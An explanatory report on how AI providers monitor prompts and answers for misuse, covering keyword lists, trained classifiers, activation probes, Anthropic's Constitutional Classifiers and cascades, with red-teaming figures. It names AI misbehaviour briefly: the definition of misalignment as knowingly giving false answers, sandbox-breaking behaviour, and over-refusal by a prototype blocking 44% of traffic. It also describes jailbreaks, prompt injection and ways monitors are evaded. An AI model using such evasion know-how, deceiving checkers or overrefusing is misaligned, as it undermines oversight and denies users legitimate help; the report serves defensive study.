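# Monitoring the instructions given to AI systems to detect and limit misuse

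## What does it mean to monitor the instructions given to an AI system?

Misuse monitoring means screening what people ask an AI model to do, to find and stop those who want its help to cause harm. It is possible because most of the strongest models each run on computers controlled by a single company, the provider. A user's prompt (the text or other input to the model) travels to the provider's servers and the answer travels back, so the provider can process both. A monitor is a system, separate from the AI model, that reads this traffic and scores how suspicious it is.

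Large providers now do this routinely. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers everyone who sends input to the company's Claude models, prohibits uses ranging from spam to biological weapons. A team at the company runs "detection and monitoring" to enforce it. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a documentation page for software developers, describes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that grades requests by risk. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind define monitoring as both detecting an attempt to reach a model's dangerous capabilities and responding in a way that prevents severe harm.

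### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a program that searches a network for machines with a known security hole. The assistant belongs to an operator, a business that offers its users a product built on a provider's model. The operator's software adds standing instructions to the request, perhaps to discuss only programming, and sends both to the provider. The provider's model writes the program and returns it to the operator's software, which shows it to the user.

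The provider knows the operator, which pays for the traffic, but may know nothing about the operator's users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that operators attach an identifier to each user's requests. The identifier is a hash, a scrambled form of the username or email address that conceals the name but stays the same across requests. When suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a set level, OpenAI may temporarily cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If the operator has sent no identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the operator's whole organisation.

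A monitor can check five places along this route. The first is the prompt, before the model starts processing it. The second is the model's internal state, the long series of numbers that represents what the model is processing, which a small classifier can read while the model computes. The third is the answer, which OpenAI sometimes delays while extra checks run. If the request fails those checks, the user sees none of the answer. The fourth applies if the assistant can run the program as well as write it, because a monitor can then check each action it takes with such a tool. The fifth is the account's history, which lets the provider compare today's request with earlier ones.

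A monitor on the prompt can stop a request before the model answers, but it has to predict what the model would say, and it relies on text written by the person who may be attempting misuse. A monitor on the answer checks the help the model was about to give. A monitor on the user's history can detect someone who splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, but only if the provider keeps records on all users.

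### Flags, thresholds and errors

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three design choices: which part of the record it receives, how often it makes a judgement, and how it turns its input into a suspicion score. The paper's monitors give scores from 1 to 10. The provider picks a threshold, and a score at or above it produces a flag.

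Suppose the coding assistant passes on 1,000 requests, 10 of them from people who intend to break into someone else's network. With the threshold at 7, the monitor flags 8 of those 10 requests and 20 of the 990 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful requests that it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags, is about 2%. If the provider lowers the threshold to 5, the monitor flags 9 of the harmful requests and 99 of the harmless ones, which raises recall to 90% and the false-positive rate to 10%.

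Changing the threshold trades missed misuse against false positives, and only a better monitor can reduce both. Where to set it depends largely on how many flags the provider's staff can review, so Pramod and colleagues keep the false-positive rate below 10% and measure how much harm a monitor catches within that limit. Recall means very little without the false-positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

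Some of the errors arise because a request can be worded the same way whether its purpose is legitimate or harmful. The program that searches for vulnerable machines is dual-use, meaning useful for both kinds of purpose, and a hospital's network administrator and an intruder could ask for it in identical words. Anthropic permits users to search for weaknesses in systems they own and forbids searching other systems without the owner's authorisation, but the prompt may not include any information about who owns the network. The company therefore states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and it lets security researchers and life scientists apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

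The intruder may also disguise the request with a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks get around that training often enough that *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, bases part of its case for monitoring on them. Since refusal sometimes fails, the provider needs a way to notice the first failures and limit what the same person can do next. Monitors must also withstand jailbreaks, because an attacker who knows about a monitor can try to get past it as well as the model's safeguards.

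### Watching the user and watching the AI

Researchers also use "monitoring" to mean supervising an AI system that may itself misbehave. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and the system may be doing exactly what it was told. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving answers that it knows are false but that human checkers don't catch.

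Either kind of monitor can read the same transcript and produce the same sort of score. But a company that watches its AI agent for sabotage is monitoring software, whereas catching misuse, as de Mello Barreto points out, means watching the behaviour of individual users. Privacy is therefore a much greater concern in monitoring for misuse than in monitoring for sabotage by an AI agent. From here on, "monitoring" on its own means monitoring how people use AI systems.

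Prompt injection, a common attack, doesn't fit neatly into either category. A third party hides an instruction in an email or web page, and the AI system reads it and follows it as though it came from the user. Pramod and colleagues reasonably count this as misuse because a person with bad intent is steering the model, but the flag appears on the victim's account.

### How the idea developed

Misuse monitoring is older than the chatbots it now mostly applies to. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues looked for ways to keep criminals and hostile states from obtaining AI while still allowing researchers to publish openly. One option, which they called central access licensing, would let customers use a capability on the owner's computers, under terms and conditions, without receiving the underlying code. The owner could limit the speed of use,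 which would hamper large-scale abuse, and could take legal action against customers who broke the terms. Companies already sold image recognition this way for commercial reasons.

Brundage and colleagues had doubts about this arrangement, partly because outsiders might reconstruct a model by querying it many times. It would also concentrate AI services in a few organisations, and some participants in the workshop behind the report thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat. The report left the question "How effectively can a service provider determine whether AI uses are malicious?" for later research. If providers can't do this well, the ban on malicious use in their terms and conditions would do little until after the misuse had happened.

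Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, took up that question for the services then on sale, such as translation, speech and face recognition. Their design builds on the fact that providers already count requests because they charge for each one. A component called the Audit Informer gathers evidence, including the time, size and origin of each request, the images or recordings that the customer sends, the results that go back, by-products such as the numerical encoding of a face, and profiles of typical use. A second component, the Misuse Detector, analyses this evidence and raises an alert when a customer's behaviour meets certain criteria, called misuse indicators. The researchers worked out a set of these indicators for face and object recognition.

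| Indicator | What it may point to | What the provider has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| A high rate of face-detection requests | Surveillance of a population | Request counts, which billing already records |
| Many faces in one image or video | Surveillance of a population | The number of faces that the service finds |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | Counts of matches or, more intrusively, the images themselves |
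| Repeated attempts to identify particular people | A threat to those people's privacy | Records of images and results |
| Objects on a blacklist, such as protest placards | A controversial application, such as the screening of protests | Results from the object-recognition service |

The evidence in the last column becomes more sensitive as the suspicion becomes more specific. A provider can measure the rate of requests without opening any pictures, but to detect that a customer is tracking one person, it must keep some record of that person's face.

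Javadi and colleagues proposed detecting unforeseen misuse by looking for anomalies, such as a customer who suddenly uses face recognition far more than before, or whose pattern of use resembles no other customer's. Javadi, Norval and colleagues tested part of the scheme in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (2021) and found that clustering methods, which group similar data points, showed promise for estimating how many different faces a customer was processing.

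In their 2020 paper, Javadi and colleagues caution that patterns of use will often be "only indicative of possible misuse", and that an alert should lead to a closer look. A high rate of face-detection requests, for example, could equally come from a police force scanning a square or a photo service sorting its customers' holiday pictures. They still preferred uncertain signals to having none, which they described as "running blind".

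The researchers also foresaw that European law might discourage providers from monitoring, and suspected that some would rather "play dumb". Data protection rules could require explicit consent from the people in the images, whom a provider cannot identify without first processing the images. The liability rules of the time protected a hosting company as long as it did not know of illegal activity, so a provider that looked for such activity might lose its protection.

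### From face recognition to language models

Monitors use these indicators to infer a customer's purpose from the traffic, because a photograph does not show why somebody wants it analysed. People often state their purpose in a prompt to a language model, or at least describe what they want. That gave monitors much more to read, and OpenAI was soon working seriously on monitoring prompts for misuse. In June 2020 it opened its GPT-3 models to outside developers through an online interface, at first only with its approval.

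OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Its staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software, but they also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. An early cap on output length had little effect on violations. OpenAI ended its waiting list after growing more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, so monitoring partly replaced vetting customers in advance. The number of actors stopped doesn't measure how many went unnoticed, and OpenAI asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

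*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the theory for this kind of arrangement. Structured access lets people use an AI system through controlled interactions, without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. Use controls govern who may do what with the system, while modification and reproduction controls stop people from removing the use controls. The paper's main example was GPT-3. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, disallowed others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

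Rules about how people use a model are enforceable only if somebody can observe that use. Shevlane argues that the developer of a cloud service can enforce its rules because it can see how people interact with the model and block those who break them. In theory, the developer could also tell from the prompts if a business that had promised a chatbot for mathematics questions had quietly turned it into a general text generator. The developer can do none of this once people run the model on their own machines, as they can with an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download.

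Shevlane takes most seriously the old objection about concentrated power, since a company that watches and polices all use makes many decisions on everyone's behalf. He replies in part that governments or independent bodies could set the rules the company applies. He adds that releasing a model openly gives each person the freedom to use it but gives nobody a say over how others use it. These replies address the concern about who writes the rules better than the concern about being watched, and he lists user privacy among the problems still to solve.

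Tools for screening prompts at scale were being developed at the same time. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, which outside developers could also use. The classifier scores a prompt or answer separately in eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and three severe forms (sexual content involving minors, threats against groups, and extremely graphic violence). In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% (about one in 2,500) included self-harm and 0.017% (about one in 6,000) included hateful content with threats.

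Markov and colleagues warn that such tools produce disproportionate false positives in discussions of groups that are frequent targets of hate. An early version of their tool, for example, rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The tool's eight categories also cover only offensive or distressing content, so even a perfectly accurate version would not flag a polite request for a program that breaks into a network.

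### What changes when models act

The moderation classifier judged one text at a time, but language models increasingly work as agents that run in a loop. At each step, the model either writes text or uses a tool, such as a web browser or an email account, then reads the result before the next step. A single run can contain text from the user, websites and strangers' emails, any of which can influence what the model does next.

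A monitor's usefulness depends partly on when it flags an exchange. In one example from Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14 of a long exchange and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that had shown no sign of harm, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft. The researchers credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the point when the agent first commits to a harmful action and the point when the attacker's goal is achieved. In their test cases of prompt injection, that window is typically two messages long.

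A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it judges. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors that assess the content of the conversation with monitors that assess the agent's latest action. On prompt injections, the content monitors scored 0.52 and the action monitors 0.99, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless runs. The practice began with reading the user's instructions, but that alone misses attacks whose instructions come from somewhere else.

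Long tasks also give users more opportunity to misuse a system gradually. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people can repurpose an agent through sequences of apparently benign tasks, and that outside evaluations at fixed intervals are poorly suited to detecting misuse that unfolds over a long period. *Magnet* (2026) finds a weakness in monitors that assess each session separately, because a user can collect a harmful capability piece by piece in conversations that each look innocent. It proposes tracking what a user has progressively enabled the system to produce, which would make the account's history, rather than the single prompt, the main object of monitoring.

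## How does a monitor recognise a dangerous request?

A monitor has to turn whatever traffic it receives into a suspicion score. Developers have four main ways to do this: keyword lists, classifiers trained on labelled texts, reasoning models that apply a written policy, and small classifiers that read the AI model's internal state. Each has weaknesses that the others partly offset, so the strongest published systems combine several.

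### Keyword lists

The simplest monitor checks requests for words on a list. Developers can build the list by finding words that appear often in harmful prompts and comparatively rarely elsewhere. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* (2025) applies this approach to a dataset of 14,500 harmful prompts and produces a list of 550 words, including "bomb", "suicide" and "revenge".

Keyword lists remain in wide use partly because checking a prompt against one takes almost no computing and staff can see exactly which word caused a flag. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, tells providers to screen user input with keywords, classification models and other means. Its reference appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly.

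Most alarming words also have harmless uses. *EGS* (2026) describes a list of 350 keywords for educational chatbots. Its developers found that "hate speech" scored as high-risk, yet students legitimately ask how hate speech differs from free speech, so they removed or down-weighted such phrases. Crude matching causes further errors. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a keyword detector for AI answers that found "harm" inside "harmless" and "drug" inside "drugstore". It gave a harm score of 30 to a polite refusal containing the words "harmful", "illegal" and "address", but would give 0 to a dangerous answer that used none of the listed words.

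Many keyword lists would miss a request for a program that finds vulnerable machines on a network, because the request uses the ordinary vocabulary of network administration. Adding "network" and "scan" to the lists would also flag routine requests from a large share of IT professionals.

### Trained text classifiers

Developers train a classifier by collecting texts, labelling each one harmful or harmless, and adjusting the classifier's internal weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The simplest classifiers weigh single words and pairs of words, so "kill" can count for less when "process" follows it, as it often does in computing. Larger classifiers are language models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrow task, and they can take the whole prompt into account.

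OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy behind the labels. It has to infer the rule from the differences between the two sets of examples. If the provider changes its policy, it has to retrain the classifier, and gathering enough examples can be slow and expensive.

The classifier may also learn the wrong rule. If every training prompt that mentions chlorine gas is labelled "harmful", a classifier can match the labels perfectly by learning the phrase alone. It then does the same job as a keyword list but uses more computation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier, tries to prevent this with paired examples. Its source pool contains 155,769 harmless prompts, generated to match each category of harmful prompt in topic and alarming vocabulary and to differ only in intent.

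### Reasoning models that apply a written policy

A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can apply a written policy directly. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which developers combine an instruction, the policy and the content into a single prompt. The model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy, and the system compares this probability with a threshold.

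OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, work this way. A provider that wants to cover a new kind of misuse can edit the policy without retraining the model, and its staff can read the reasoning behind each verdict. OpenAI recommends the approach for new or fast-changing harms, for subtle cases, and for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy and reasons about how it applies. Reasoning also takes time and computing. In some of its launches in 2025, the company spent as much as 16% of total computing on safety reasoning, even though it uses small classifiers to select what the reasoning model reads. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model with a fast mode, which gives only a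 verdict, and a reasoning mode, which first explains how the supplied policy applies.

### Activation classifiers

All of these methods process the text separately from the AI model that is going to answer it. That model has to process the prompt anyway, and an activation classifier, or probe, makes use of this work. As a language model handles each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record these numbers for many labelled prompts and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. The simplest version, a linear probe, uses this formula:

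score = σ(w·h + b)

- h is the model's internal state: the list of activations at the chosen layer, often several thousand numbers long.
- w is a list of weights of the same length, which the probe learns in training. A positive weight means that a high activation at that position counts towards harm, and a negative weight means that it counts against.
- w·h is the sum obtained by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
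- b is a constant, also learned, that shifts the total up or down.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any total into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model had only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had learned w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1. Then w·h is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, adding b gives 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe would flag this prompt.

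A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activations, so the developers must also decide how to combine the tokens' scores. This choice strongly affects accuracy on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed among very large amounts of code, because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged too many harmless prompts. One caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

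For most of their further tests, the researchers chose a compromise probe that computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts, even though it was trained only on shorter prompts. Its overall error, which counts false alarms on everyday requests most heavily, was 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, had an error of 2.0% at more than 10,000 times the cost.

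The probe was much weaker against disguised requests. It missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten to look natural, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google still uses probes in Gemini to detect cyber misuse, because a monitor that is cheap to run can catch people who make less effort to evade it.

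*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that a probe is also tied to the internal geometry of one version of a model, so an update can make it stale. The provider may then have to collect labelled prompts and fit the probe again. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) suggests that providers might avoid this work, at least where the new model keeps its predecessor's representation of harm. A text classifier doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the model's internal activations.

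### Harmful intent and harsh wording

There is mixed evidence at best that probes can use a model's internal state to detect harm that a prompt's wording conceals. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 activation-based monitors on 15 open models, using reworded prompts unlike those in the training data. At the last token of the user's instruction, the probes did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples. The activations may still hold extra information about harm that these probes did not find.

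Monitors that read the model's internal state just before the answer began caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same number of false alarms. But the gain tracked the model's own decision about whether to refuse, so these monitors tend to fail on harmful prompts that the model would answer, which is where the provider most needs them.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a similar overlap in text classifiers. The study used 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions with the same aim, ranging from blunt to indirect. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect. The monitors, all set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, also flagged blunt requests more often. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, flagged 94% of the blunt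 requests and only 15% of the indirect ones. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, which reasons from a policy, varied least, but its rate still fell from 76% to 59%.

Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of these, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153, and two probes missed 259 and 270. A monitor's recall on an ordinary test set can therefore be misleading, because many of the requests it catches may be ones the model would have refused anyway.

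Better training data removed much of the weakness. Karne retrained one text classifier, Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness. Its recall on the requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. A monitor's training data seems to matter at least as much as whether it reads text or activations. Anthropic's best-known monitors are named after the way the company produces their training data.

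### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. The concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without scientific training would need correct, detailed help at many stages of making such a weapon, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use to them.

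They illustrate this with a simple calculation for a 50-step process. A person using an unguarded AI model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the guarded model, the person still gets detailed help on 60% of steps but only partial help on the rest, where the chance of success is 50%. The average chance per step is then 77%, and the probability of finishing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores that the person could ask again after a mistake, so the real reduction could be far smaller.

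Building the system starts with a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In the chemical weapons version, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The allowed list teaches the classifiers where the boundary lies. Without it, they refuse harmless requests more often.

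The developers then generate synthetic training data with a "helpful-only" model, a version of the AI that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This model writes prompts that cover the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite some in the form of known jailbreaks. An automated attacker writes further jailbreaks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless material. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new data in the same way.

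They train two classifiers on this data. The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label a prompt as harmful or harmless. It is also trained to block prompts that ask for a coded answer, which the output classifier might not recognise as harmful.

The output classifier checks the answer as the AI model produces it, so users can start reading at once instead of waiting for the system to check the finished answer. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. To train the classifier, the developers compare its estimate after every token with the correct label for the whole answer.

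Stopping an answer midway helps only if it happens before the answer reveals a harmful amount of information. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases, about 1.2% of the attempts, the output classifier stopped the answer only after a harmful amount of information had appeared.

### The first red-teaming results

To test an early prototype, Anthropic hired red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and estimates that 183 actively took part. Each received ten forbidden questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew out the answers. An answer counted if a grading model judged that it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a typical answer from an unguarded model.

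The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports successfully answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the graders required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. Many of the better-scoring answers exploited the grading, for example by being very long, and were less useful than their scores suggested.

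This prototype was far too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The company therefore built a new version with a longer list of allowed content, a smaller underlying model and new thresholds. It tested that version on automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, including types that had not appeared in training. Claude's own safety training blocked 14% of the attempts, and adding the classifiers raised this to more than 95%.

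On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Human red-teamers had not specifically attacked this system, so Sharma and colleagues showed strong resistance to human attackers in one system and an acceptable refusal rate in another. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that a bug bounty programme against the first generation had produced one universal jailbreak.

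### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Further testing, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found attacks in which the prompt looked harmless to the input classifier and the answer looked harmless to the output classifier. Only someone who read both could see the harm, because the prompt determined what the words in the answer meant.

These attacks also made the AI model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but it scored 32% and 49% under two such attacks. An attacker might therefore get past the classifiers but receive poor advice. However, the loss varied, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

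Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer as it appears, with the prompt still in view. Red-teaming tested for "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It found 13 in 695,000 queries with the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 with the exchange classifier. That is less than half the rate, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Computing costs rose by 50% because a larger classifier now had to read every answer.

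### The arithmetic of a cascade

To reduce this cost, the developers turned to a cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of requests, the average cost per request is:

average cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose that the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per request, the second uses 50, and the first stage sends 2% of requests to the second. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units per request, compared with 50 if the second stage checked every request. For 100,000 requests, the provider uses 200,000 units instead of 5 million.

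The saving comes with a limit on recall. Let R₁ be the share of harmful requests that the first stage passes on, and R₂ the share of those that the second stage flags. Then:

overall recall = R₁ × R₂ ≤ R₁

The inequality holds because R₂ cannot exceed 1. If 100 harmful requests arrive and the first stage passes on 90, even a perfect second stage can flag only those 90, because the other ten never reach it.

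Providers therefore set the first stage to be oversensitive. An unnecessary referral uses some computing but doesn't interrupt the user, since the second stage can still clear the request. In the example, lowering the first stage's threshold until it refers 10% of requests would raise the average computing per request to 6 units, still far below 50.

Kramár and colleagues use a variation with two thresholds. Their system lets a request through if the probe's score is low, flags it immediately if the score is high, and consults a language model only if the score falls in between. It still misses any harmful request that scores below the lower threshold. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the system had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

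### From the first cascade to the production system

The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built used two language models. The first stage used about a third as much computing as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the cascade's average computing is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 of the second stage's, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it. Computing fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from a newer and more efficient second-stage classifier, which alone would have cut computing to a third.

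Most of the money was going on the first stage, so the obvious next step was to replace it with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

Their probe scores an exchange continuously while the answer appears, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% during the shared opening, because one of the two is labelled harmful. The developers instead gave more weight to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless without much penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens,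 which prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer.

The resulting production system works in two steps. The probe reads every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines their results:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Here z is each monitor's score before the logistic function converts it to a probability. The probe's score therefore has slightly more weight in the final decision than the score of the language model it triggers.

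Combining the probe and the text classifier improved accuracy as well as lowering cost. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, so each caught some attacks that the other missed. Karne found little such benefit among general-purpose monitors. With false positives held at 1%, averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of 21 pairs. Training may explain the difference. Anthropic trained both of its monitors on many examples from one narrow field, including disguised attacks, whereas Karne's probes learned from 3,000 prompts of many kinds.

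Anthropic ran the production system in a shadow test on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. It needed about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier on its own. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, a larger model.

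| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the system needs less computation. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%. The drop from that version is modest, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the production system does. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many of the refused queries were harmless, which depends on how rare real misuse is.

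The production system held up well against human attackers. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break it, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, but no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

The ranking of the systems is less certain than it looks in the table. The 198,000 attempts produced only one high-risk vulnerability, but they would have produced about four at the older pair's rate and about two at the two-model cascade's rate, so the low count could be partly luck. The bounty programme also missed a universal jailbreak for the two-model cascade, which expert red-teamers outside the programme found with substantial effort and automated tools.

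Some failures came from software bugs rather than from a classifier missing something dangerous. During the red-teaming of the first prototype, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues encountered such bugs again and concluded that providers must test the whole system, because the software can keep sending an answer after the classifier has correctly flagged it.

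## How well do the monitors on today's leading models work?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run cascades of this kind on their strongest public models. With each release, they publish a system card describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In the companies' own tests, the monitors catch most harmful requests, and OpenAI's do better on biology than on cybersecurity. Skilled outside testers have still found ways to get harmful requests past the monitors.

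### The latest releases

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. The company said it adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this statement in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks the adjustment only partly solved the problem. A newer model can therefore be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces, which leaves more for the monitors to catch.

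Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the same month. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes classifiers that block most biology research tasks and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security hole). Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests instead, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. Vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards.

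In early testing, the classifiers produced about 55% fewer blocks on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The drop could mean that the classifiers make fewer mistakes or that they miss more misuse, and we can't tell which from the number of blocks alone. Anthropic's own assessment is that the safeguards are as robust as before.

Such assessments can date quickly, as they did for Fable 5, the first model in this line. In its launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company judged that breaking its cyber safeguards would be very hard but not impossible. Within weeks, a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's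 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned by 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is an impressive result against a known attack, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and no critical-severity jailbreak.

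OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also appeared in September, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI made the model refuse most dual-use cyber requests and gave the monitors more context to read.

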